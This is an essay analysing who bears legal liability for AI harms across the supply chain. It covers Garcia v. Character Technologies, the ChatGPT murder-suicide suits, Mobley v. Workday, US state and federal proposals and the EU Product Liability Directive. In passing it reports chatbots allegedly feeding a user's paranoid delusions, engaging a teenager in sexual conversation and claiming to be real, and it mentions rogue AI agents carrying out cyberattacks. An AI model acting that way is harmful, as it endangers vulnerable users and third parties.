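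Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and he thinks the app's design is itself expression. His criticism is persuasive for the humanlike characters, because their stuttering and their claims to be real consist of words. It is much less persuasive for the missing age check, which an expert could assess without reading any conversations. This matters for suppliers because age checks usually belong to the app, whereas a tendency to sound human may come from the model. So the defect on which Conway based the component claim against Google was also one of the hardest to separate from speech.

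In the triage clinic, a patient could sue over the lack of a rule that sends chest pain cases to a nurse. If the patient complains only that the chatbot wrote "rest at home," the supplier will answer that the claim is about words rather than the product's design.

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents *Garcia* as applying the federal judge's approach to AI. But *Garcia* is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and it left related defenses unresolved. Conway said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's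 *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that she did not address Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from many claims over content provided by others.

### Would the ruling reach every model developer?

Google rejected the decision. Its spokesperson Jose Castaneda called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (The Star, *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother*, 2025). Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman welcomed the ruling. He told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that it was historic for Google to face liability as a component maker for supplying digital infrastructure, and that same prospect worried other suppliers.

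Goldman feared that any developer who lets another company build on its model could now be strictly liable for whatever harm results. He predicted that developers would respond by keeping their models for their own products, and that a few large companies would dominate the industry even more. He added that he did not know enough about product liability to judge how new the court's reasoning was.

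The facts alleged against Google were unusual. It had allegedly built the earlier model, declined to release it for safety reasons and then supplied tailored computing to the engineers who left to launch something similar. Most developers license the same model on similar terms to thousands of customers whose products they did not help create. Conway did not say that such a license would be enough, and she expressly excluded a company whose only contribution was technology it had made public.

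Some of her reasoning could still apply to ordinary developers. The developer that hosts the clinic's model also supplies something indispensable, because the chatbot cannot answer patients if the developer's servers are down. If supplying something indispensable counted as substantial participation, every developer that hosts a model for other firms would be at risk of liability, and so would the cloud provider. Her other consideration, whether the supplier adapted its service to one customer, is a better test and fits the Restatement's comments on parts designed for a particular product. It would cover a developer that fine-tunes the model for the clinic but not one that offers every customer the same connection.

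The ruling on knowledge could also affect other developers. Every major developer studies the dangers of its models, and many publish the results. If a court treated such research as proof that the developer knew a customer's product was defective, almost all of them would become potential accomplices. A more sensible rule would require evidence that the developer knew something about the customer's product, such as complaints from that product's users.

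Part of what Goldman fears could happen even without *Garcia*. If a court considers a model a product, its developer could already be liable under section 5 for a defect in the model itself, even if the developer took no part in the customer's design.

### A settlement before any evidence

A federal defendant usually cannot appeal a ruling like Conway's until the case ends. The defendants asked for permission to appeal early, and she refused on July 15, 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The next test would have been summary judgment, when a judge decides from the evidence whether a trial is necessary.

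A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before the case got that far. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants settled four other cases. The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

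After Conway's order, no trial or appeals court ruled on the component theory in *Garcia*. Lawyers can cite the order as a reason to let a similar claim proceed, but it does not establish that Google supplied a component or knew about a defect. The settlement does not establish either point, because a company may have good reason to avoid a long lawsuit it expects to win, as the implant suppliers found.

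### Microsoft and the release of GPT-4o

The next prominent suit against an AI company's partner made a different argument. In August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. In December 2025 the bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco, alleging that the chatbot fed Soelberg's paranoid delusions and turned him against her. According to the complaint, it was the first case against an AI company over harm to someone other than the user (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025).

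According to Fortune (2025), the estate says that Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, approved a riskier new version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The suit also accuses Microsoft of profiting from the model, GPT-4o, and helping to bring it to market (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI's published description of the model's safety work thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment."

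The case against Microsoft resembles the Nevada case over Dow Chemical's safety tests more than it resembles the case against Google. If Microsoft took on part of GPT-4o's safety review, it may have owed a duty of reasonable care in that review to the people the model endangered. But a line thanking Microsoft does not show which tests it ran, what it learned or whether it could have stopped the release. Merely profiting from an investment would be a much weaker basis for liability.

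Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate suit in federal court, and reports of that case name only Altman and OpenAI organizations as defendants. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit or pause it because of the Adams case, but he did not rule on the merits. Courthouse News reports in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* that he noted that what OpenAI knew about the risk of a user harming himself might differ from what it knew about the risk to someone else. That distinction could also matter for Microsoft, which may not have known that ChatGPT endangered Soelberg's mother even if it knew that ChatGPT could worsen a user's delusions.

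The Adams suit has joined a group of ChatGPT cases before one San Francisco judge, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The court had coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, which keeps different judges from having to manage the same disputes but does not indicate whether the claims are sound. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of claims could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years.

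OpenAI itself remains the main target. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed new suits against it (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Negligence and the malfunction doctrine

Much of the argument in *Garcia* was about whether an app is a product. A negligence claim avoids that question, which is one attraction of the approach Ramakrishnan defends in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He notes that product liability may not cover a model that a developer releases openly, shares privately or uses only inside the company. A negligence claim can cover all three cases because it concerns the developer's conduct.

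He objects to general strict liability because developers would pay for the harm their models cause but could not collect all of the benefits. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million and gives other people $30 million in benefits they do not pay for. It also causes $15 million in injuries that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $25 million on balance, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 million and so would not release the model. Under negligence, the developer would release it, and the injured people would bear the $15 million. The argument is more convincing if insurance or a public fund compensates them.

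Ramakrishnan also considers vicarious liability, under which a developer would be liable for its model much as an employer is liable for an employee. Courts would then have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine, and they have no obvious standard for that.

The main difficulty with negligence is proof. Garcia could read her son's conversations, but the companies held the evidence of how they had trained and tested the model. Product liability law has a partial solution, the malfunction doctrine. If a new toaster explodes on first use, the owner need not identify the faulty wire, because toasters do not normally explode unless they are defective. Ramakrishnan's proposal would bring a similar rule into negligence cases. If a model did something close to a crime, or something plainly unsafe, the case could go to a jury, which could still find that the developer had been careful.

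He would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, for which negligence law often provides no remedy. A developer could then be liable if its model defrauded or tormented someone in a way that would be seriously wrongful if a person did it.

Sewell's sexual conversations with the app could fit this approach, since an adult who had them with a 14-year-old might be committing a crime. His last exchange is harder to classify because a request to "come home" could sound harmless without the earlier conversations. A jury would have to decide whether a safe chatbot should have recognized what he meant.

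The doctrine would help less against companies further up the supply chain. If the clinic's chatbot tells a stroke patient to stay at home, the advice is plainly unsafe, but the fault may lie in the model or in the integrator's instruction to avoid unnecessary ambulance calls. The toaster's owner would face the same problem if an electrician had rewired the toaster. If the chatbot gave the same advice when the conversation was replayed without the integrator's instruction, that could point to the model.

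Even then, the patient would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant that creates a foreseeable risk owes this duty only if it was also in a position to control the risk. Conway found this condition met because the defendants had released Character.AI to the public, but she did not consider Google separately, and Google denied having distributed the app. At trial, Garcia would have had to show what Google could have done to make the app safer, such as attaching safety conditions to its cloud contract.

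## Mobley v. Workday and American laws that divide duties by role

Megan Garcia tried to hold Google liable for what it had contributed to another company's product. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is suing Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort applications. He says Workday did part of the employers' own work by deciding who got past the first stage of hiring. His suit doesn't name any of those employers as defendants.

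### A hundred rejections

An applicant who clicks on a job ad may land on a Workday page within the employer's website, where he creates an account and uploads a résumé. Some employers also ask for a Workday-branded test. If the employer has switched on the Candidate Skills Match feature, the software extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé, compares them, and usually reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday gained two more features when it acquired HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

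Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Mobley's allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer had turned him down. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

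Mobley inferred that software had rejected him. His main claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not the employer intends it. Lin let the claim proceed and compared his record to that of 100 qualified applicants like him who all failed to get a job with one employer. The record was enough for a complaint, but it is weak evidence of bias without figures for younger or white applicants, since many people send out 100 applications without success. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because a company can know that its tools have unequal effects without intending them.

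### Why Workday could be the employers' agent

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency and dismissed that theory for good. The statutes define employment agencies as businesses that regularly "procure" workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the openings himself before he reached Workday's platform, and screening people who have already applied is not procuring them.

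The statutes' definition of "employer," however, includes "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. She relied partly on an older case about a firm that administered retirement benefits using mortality tables that favored men. The employer had given the firm responsibility for benefits, so the firm was liable too. In Lin's view, such a firm should not escape liability by instead selling the employer a program that does the same calculation.

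This theory does not reach products that take no part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others. The employer with the spreadsheet chose the rule that excluded older applicants, whereas an employer using Workday may not know what rule the software applied.

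Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that deliberately builds software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be liable.

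An agent is also liable for its own conduct, which makes this theory easier to prove than aiding and abetting. Mobley had accused Workday of helping its customers to discriminate, in breach of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed that claim in 2024 because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of any discrimination. By June 2026 the plaintiffs were suing Workday as an agent under the same Act, and Lin let that claim proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability.

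The theory has weaknesses. In ordinary agency law, an agent agrees to act for someone else and remains under that person's control. But Lin treated Workday's apparent independence from the employers who used it as a reason to hold it liable, because if they did control it, suing them might be enough. Workday also argued that the appeals court above her had already ruled out separate liability for agents in an earlier case. She replied that the case concerned individual supervisors, not outside companies, and that Workday had raised the point too late. No appeals court has reviewed her answer.

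It is also unclear how far up the supply chain her reasoning applies. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot takes part in the decision more than a spreadsheet does, but its developer never offered to screen applicants for that employer and may not know that the chatbot is doing so. The developer therefore has a good argument that the employer delegated nothing to it. A developer that knowingly supplies a model for ranking applicants would be closer to Workday, which sells its software for recruiting.

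The theory also comes from the wording of employment statutes, so it could help a nursing applicant rejected by the triage clinic's software, but not a patient the clinic's chatbot told to stay at home.

### From one applicant to millions

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

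This definition does not require the software to have made the final decision. Workday said its AI could not reject anyone unless the employer participated in some way, but Lin thought a "low" score could be enough. Applicants also do not have to prove that they would otherwise have got the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still matter if they ask for money.

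Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. The 1.1 billion figure counts applications, not people, and includes applications to employers that never switched on the AI. Lin rejected this objection, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." In July 2025 she added applicants whom HiredScore's features had assessed, and in December she approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

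Workday also has a defense that does not depend on its role. In January 2026 it argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held (HR Dive). Lin had followed a 2017 decision from her own court that allowed applicants to bring them. Her order of March 6 again let disparate impact claims proceed, as Mealey's reported in *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). The lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But if a higher court agrees with Workday about applicants, the federal age claim will fail even if Workday was the employers' agent.

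More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which would leave each member to sue alone. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it said would "sweep in millions of applicants." Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." Workday also said that two different companies had built the features, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined.

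The point about configuration could be strong, because if 500 employers use the software in 500 different ways, a single trial may not be able to establish what happened to everyone. Lin gave the plaintiffs the benefit of the doubt in 2025 and left the evidence for later. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives March 9, 2027 as the date of the hearing on the age collective. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

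Private lawsuits now matter more than they did when Mobley sued. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, filed a brief supporting his case in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue.

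### What Workday can see of its customers' choices

Workday can see whether a customer has switched on its AI features. It stores the applicants' data on its own systems, and with a customer's consent it can look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave a particular person. But its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. Workday also cannot tell from a score whether a recruiter never opened the "low" applications or read every résumé and ignored the scores.

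These contracts became an obstacle when the plaintiffs tried to get the applicant data. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand it over because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. The contract states that the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) concludes that the ruling depended almost entirely on such wording. Yet some of the organizations the plaintiffs asked for the data told them to get it from Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Beeler encouraged both sides to agree on a solution.

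She also let Workday withhold its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the tests in a published fact sheet. A month later, a spokesperson told HR Dive that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Applicants cannot check that assurance. A vendor may have good reason to want confidential advice about a test that goes badly, but the ruling also encourages vendors to route all their testing through lawyers.

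Beeler did order Workday to produce demographic records about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire. Workday is both the supplier and the deployer of those tools when it fills its own vacancies.

A vendor may be able to detect a bias that no single customer would notice. Suppose its software gives a good score to 40 percent of younger applicants but only 30 percent of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 20 older applicants would see about six good scores instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 1,000 such employers, older applicants would get about 6,000 good scores instead of 8,000, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain. To detect this, the vendor would need some indication of applicants' ages, which Lin suggested graduation dates could often provide.

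### State laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care. It applies to automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing.

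Under this law, a company like Workday would have to tell employers what its software is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and what its known limits are. The employer would have to tell applicants that it uses such software, explain a rejection, and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Each firm's duties concern things it should know. If an applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the software company and the employer can each be held responsible for their share of the fault. The state attorney general enforces the new duties, so an applicant cannot sue just because the employer never explained a rejection.

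California's AB 316, a much shorter law in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. This covers the model developer, the integrator and the deployer. The law prevents them from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove a claim, and each defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than someone else.

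Under AB 316, the integrator in the clinic's case could not excuse itself by saying that the chatbot decided on its own to send a stroke patient home. It could still argue that the developer's model was faulty, and the developer could argue that the integrator's instructions were to blame.

Similarly, Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills. This limits the deployer's defenses, whereas Lin's theory adds the vendor as a possible defendant.

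### Three federal positions

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for a careless design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused the system could be liable as if it were the developer. In some circumstances, a deployer could also be liable if the injured person cannot recover from the developer. The last rule addresses the problem that left the jaw implant patients without compensation when Vitek went bankrupt.

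The bill, which has not become law, would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably restrict the developer's liability. Without such a rule, a developer with a strong bargaining position could use its terms of service to pass the cost of its legal liability to a small clinic. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for ordinary bargaining between large companies, and courts would have to decide how much.

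The White House took a different approach in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which it sent to Congress in March 2026. The framework recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. This is easy to defend when a swindler uses a general-purpose model to write fraudulent letters and the developer had no reason to know. It is harder to apply to hiring software. Workday would say that any unlawful decision was its customer's, but on Lin's reading of California law, the company took part in the hiring process and is responsible for its own conduct. Under the White House's rule, much of a case like Mobley's state claim could become a dispute over whose conduct was unlawful. The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

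In September 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their proposal is close to the opposite of what the White House recommended for the states, and neither is law. Neither plan fits rogue agents well, because there may be no third party whose misuse caused the attack.

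### Should a supplier's duties match what it knows?

BSA, a trade association of software companies whose members include Workday, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company." In BSA's account, as in the clinic example, the developer knows the model, the integrator knows its own changes, and the deployer knows how the system is actually used.

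BSA concludes that a law imposing the same duties on everyone would require some firms to do things they cannot. A developer with a million customers cannot check whether each one has a nurse or a recruiter reading the output. A developer required to do so might pry into customers' business or stop serving the riskier ones, and neither would necessarily make the system safer. The argument is sound for duties to inspect, document and supervise.

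It is weaker as an argument about liability, partly because what a firm knows depends on its own choices. Workday's contracts restrict its access to applicant data stored on its own systems, with good reason, since applicants would not want a vendor browsing their files. But if a supplier's duties depended only on its access, it could reduce them by writing contracts that restrict that access. A better rule would base duties on what the supplier could reasonably find out, for example by arranging with customers to test scores in bulk without names attached.

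BSA points to privacy law as a precedent. Many privacy statutes distinguish the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The comparison supports lighter duties for the maker of Lin's spreadsheet. It supports them less for Workday if Workday's software recommends applicants using its own criteria. Under European law, a processor that starts to decide for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller.

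The other worry is that each firm will say the next one is responsible. Workday says that its "customers maintain full control of their hiring processes." Some of the organizations asked for data pointed back to Workday. Both positions may be correct under the contracts, but the applicants still do not have the data. Widder and Nafus heard much the same in their interviews. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether anyone is to blame if the user was not at fault and the developer cannot be sued.

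That essay favors contracts for sharing foreseeable risks between AI companies and their business customers. AI systems could negotiate the terms, and the companies would be protected from lawsuits in return. Such contracts might work well between Workday and a large employer, which can bargain over who pays, but Mobley had no part in that bargain. The essay suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Without such minimums, the two companies could agree on a contract that suits them both and leaves the applicant with nothing.

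Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, would put more responsibility on developers. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that they may remain liable for what others do with their models if they had reason to expect it and are best placed to prevent the harm. She also expects liability to produce information, because developers who could be sued would have reason to monitor their systems after release, much as drug makers keep studying their drugs after approval partly because patients can sue.

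Her argument reverses BSA's, since imposing liability before suppliers know more would give them a reason to learn. But suppliers may keep what they learn private. In *Mobley*, Workday tested for bias, but the results went to its lawyers, and neither the applicants nor the public can see them. Colorado's documentation duty would help if it leads vendors to tell employers about the weaknesses they find. An employer that learns that a tool gives older applicants lower scores can switch it off, and an employer that keeps using it will find it hard to blame the vendor alone.

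## The EU Product Liability Directive and component makers' liability without fault

Under European product liability law, a supplier can owe compensation for an accident it could not see, because strict liability covers makers of defective components as well as makers of finished products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* extends these rules to software, including AI. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

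The new rules cover products that first go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from December 9. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a hosted model may not stay under them for long, because if an update or the system's own continued learning changes it substantially, the changed version counts as newly supplied.

National governments must write a directive into their own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to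 Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline for writing the Directive into national law, a patient there cannot directly enforce it against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, but if an old statute does not mention software, the company can still argue that software is not a product.

### Software, components and related services

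Under the Directive, software is now a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes by subscription, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A component is anything built into a product or connected to it, including software and "related services." A related service is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data that feeds a navigation system. The Directive still does not cover other services or internet access.

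A model inside a chatbot is clearly a component. Rented computing is harder to classify, but it seems to fit the definition of a related service because the chatbot cannot answer without the data center. A similar dependence helped tie Google to the app in *Garcia*. Under the Directive, though, the provider is liable only if the service is itself defective and makes the chatbot defective. A data center that runs the software correctly meets neither condition.

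The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a speech-recognition tool and the integrator builds it into the chatbot, the patient can hold the integrator liable for a defect in the tool, but not the volunteer.

The position of companies that release open-weight models is less certain, because supplying something for free can still be commercial. A developer that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid service may well be covered by the directive. Some open-weight licenses also limit who may use the model or for what, whereas the European Union describes open-source software as software that anyone may run, change and share. Januschewsky, a communications professional who builds his own software, is not sure but suspects that a business setting will matter more than whether the model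 is free.

### Is a model reached over the internet a product?

The Directive treats software supplied as an online service as a product but does not cover genuine services, and it does not define the boundary exactly. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), from the European Law Institute, an independent research body, describes three ways an online offering could be covered. It presents its answers as tentative until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

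On the first route, the offering is itself software that the provider makes available for others to use. The institute compares driving a car, where the driver uses a product, with taking a taxi, where the passenger buys a service from a company that uses the product. It identifies the user of a piece of software by asking who chose it over the alternatives, who decides when to run it, who enters the data, and who checks the output first.

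A patient who uses the clinic's chatbot at home is probably using a product because, although the clinic chose the chatbot, she decides when to open it, types in her symptoms and is the first to read the advice. If a nurse types in the symptoms and decides what to tell the patient, the clinic is using the software to provide a service. That changes the clinic's position but not the integrator's. In one of the institute's examples, a hospital uses an AI system that misses a patient's cancer. The hospital's interpretation of the result is a service, but the system is still a product when the patient sues its developer.

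A hosted model also appears to be a product when judged by the same questions. The integrator chooses the model, decides when to call it and writes its instructions, so the developer has supplied software for someone else to use.

The second route applies to a firm that develops software to use in its own services. In *Veedfald* (2001), one hospital made a defective fluid, and another hospital under the same local authority used it to treat a patient. The Court of Justice applied product liability even though nobody had sold the fluid. In a later case, a hospital was not liable under the product liability rules for a defective heated mattress that another company had made. By analogy, a clinic that builds its own chatbot could be liable as the manufacturer even if only its nurses use it, while a clinic that buys one usually could not. The European Law Institute is unsure whether the court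 would extend *Veedfald* to software that is closely interwoven with a service.

The third route depends on the patient downloading an app to reach the clinic. The app is a product, and the remote model that writes its replies might be a related service and therefore a component. The institute concedes that this may be "too far-fetched."

A model developer will seldom avoid liability through these distinctions when its model is part of another company's product. Once the chatbot counts as a product, the model is a component of it, whether a court would call the model software or a service. The distinctions matter more when a developer serves the public directly.

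The Directive also excludes mere information, which raises the problem about words that troubled critics of *Garcia*. The Court of Justice has refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. The institute would treat advice that a chatbot generates itself differently. Its example is a recipe for a horseradish poultice that gives the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that merely displays a user's post with that typo is like the newspaper. If the platform's AI writes the recipe, or wrongly selects the one bad version from many good ones, the software's own functioning has caused the injury. This distinction is workable, and under it bad triage advice from a chatbot would not be exempt just because it consists of words.

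### When the component's maker is liable too

The maker of the finished product is liable for a defective component that it built in or allowed another firm to build in, so it cannot defend itself against the patient's claim by blaming the model. The component's maker is liable alongside it if the component's defect made the product defective.

Making a connection technically possible does not by itself count as allowing it. If the clinic links the chatbot to a translation program that the integrator neither supplied nor approved, the integrator is not liable for that program's defects. The patient can still claim against the program's maker if the program is itself a product.

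A special defense lets a component maker avoid liability if it proves that the finished product was defective because of that product's design or the instructions that the product's maker gave the component maker. The result is often the same as under the American component parts doctrine, but here the supplier bears the burden of proof.

The developer can blame the chatbot's design if tests trace the missed emergencies to the integrator's instruction to avoid unnecessary ambulance calls, but not if the model already played down women's chest pain before the integrator worked on it. The case is harder when a specialist firm's fine-tuning and the integrator's instruction each do little damage alone but a great deal together. If the patient shows that the fine-tuned model was defective, the specialist must prove that the integrator's design was to blame, and any remaining doubt counts against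 the specialist. The patient can collect from the integrator in any case.

This would not have helped the jaw implant patients, because in Europe, too, DuPont could have blamed Vitek's design. The Directive does let governments set up compensation schemes for people whose only liable defendant is insolvent.

The directive does more for people who cannot identify or reach the manufacturer, a common problem in the public records of AI incidents. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorized representative are liable too. If the injured person cannot identify any responsible firm in the EU, they can ask a distributor, which becomes liable itself unless it names such a firm or its own supplier within a month.

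### Which dangers count as defects

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what an individual patient hopes for, although a product for children or sick people has to meet their particular needs. They also consider how the maker presents the product and what uses are reasonably foreseeable. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a developer that knows clinics use its model for triage may not be able to rely on a clause in its terms forbidding that use.

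But an injury does not prove a defect. The European Law Institute notes that errors seem to be a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, and it leaves national courts to decide whether a skin cancer app should be free from the risk of error. A model that misses 4 heart attacks in 100 might be safer than an exhausted nurse, or it might be worse than every competing model. Whether courts may weigh risks against benefits in this way is still in dispute. This may be the most important open question for a general-purpose model, because the public has no settled expectation of how well such a model should recognize a stroke.

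A supplier can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. However, this defense fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a missing safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

A developer that hosts a model and changes it the week before an accident therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe. The developer of an open-weight model is not liable for an owner's failure to install a safety update. An injured user who negligently ignored an update may also receive less compensation.

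The state-of-the-art defense protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. If a single published study showed that such models miss strokes when patients write in Spanish, the developer cannot defend itself by saying its staff never read it. For a hosted model, the relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes accessible while the developer remains in control.

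Showing that a particular answer was unpredictable also does little to help a manufacturer avoid liability. Under the Directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Selbst's point that many AI errors are unforeseeable could defeat a negligence claim, but it is much weaker under the Directive. Countries can also remove the state-of-the-art defense, within limits. Finland's draft law omits it, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others chose to keep it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

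### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable for it as a manufacturer. Safety legislation may define what counts as substantial for a particular product. If it does not, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger.

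A specialist firm that downloads an open-weight model and trains it to sort emergency patients could easily meet this test. It can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is much harder to prove for a model than for a washing machine refurbished with new hoses and its old motor, because fine-tuning can alter behavior far beyond the intended task. The firm could run the original and fine-tuned models on the patient's exact words, but if both made the same error, that would show only that the fault was probably there before fine-tuning.

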